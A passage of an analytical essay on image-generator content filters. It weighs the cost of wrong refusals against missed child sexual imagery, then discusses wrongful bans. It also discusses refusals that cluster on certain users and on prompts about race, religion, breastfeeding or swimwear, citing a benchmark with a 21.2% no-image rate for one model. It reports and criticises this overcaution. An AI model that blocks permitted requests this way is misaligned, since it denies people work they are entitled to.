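This reply works when a user requests a sexualised picture of an apparent minor and the only consequence is a refusal. Such pictures have few legitimate uses, so the harm of a wrong refusal (C_block) is small, while the harm of a miss (C_miss) is large if the child is real. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrong refusal, the provider should refuse even if there is only a 0.1% chance that the request is harmful. A doubtful request of this kind should be refused whether the ratio is 99 or 999.

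"Without limit" can't be taken literally, however. As C_miss grows, the threshold falls towards zero, and if it were infinite, a provider would have to refuse any request with the slightest chance of producing such a picture. That would rule out the family beach scene, since a model might accidentally draw one of the children in a suggestive pose. Anybody who relies on the argument has to accept some finite ratio, and then the number of wrong refusals matters again.

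The reply also does not justify mistaken bans and reports. Mark and Cassio lost far more than a picture, and they could not get their accounts back by trying another company.

The argument for accepting some wrong refusals is weakest when they keep affecting the same people. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses about 1% of harmless requests overall, but 20% of those from one user in forty and 0.5% of everyone else's. If everyone made 100 harmless requests a year, most users would be wrongly refused about once every two years, while the others would be wrongly refused twenty times a year. Those users would lose more than a little time, because they couldn't rely on the product. Trying another model won't help much if its filter makes the same mistake.

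Refusals do seem to cluster in this way. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked several models for 1,831 scenes based on common stereotypes, without mentioning the stereotyped trait. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2% of the prompts, mostly those about race, religion and profession. GPT Image 2 returned none for 0.3%. The study examined stereotypes rather than refusals, and a missing image could have a technical cause, but random faults would be unlikely to concentrate in prompts about race and religion. The gap between the two models also suggests that most of these failures were avoidable.

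For sexual content, it matters whether a mistaken refusal is avoidable. An adult who looks 17 will repeatedly be refused suggestive pictures of herself, and a provider that judges age by appearance can't allow them without also helping people who want such pictures of real 17-year-olds. The harm to her is real but narrow, and a reliable age check could remove it. When a filter blocks a picture of a breastfeeding mother or a woman in an ordinary swimsuit, it does so because of bare skin, which the rule doesn't forbid. The provider could correct that mistake without allowing any sexualised pictures of children.
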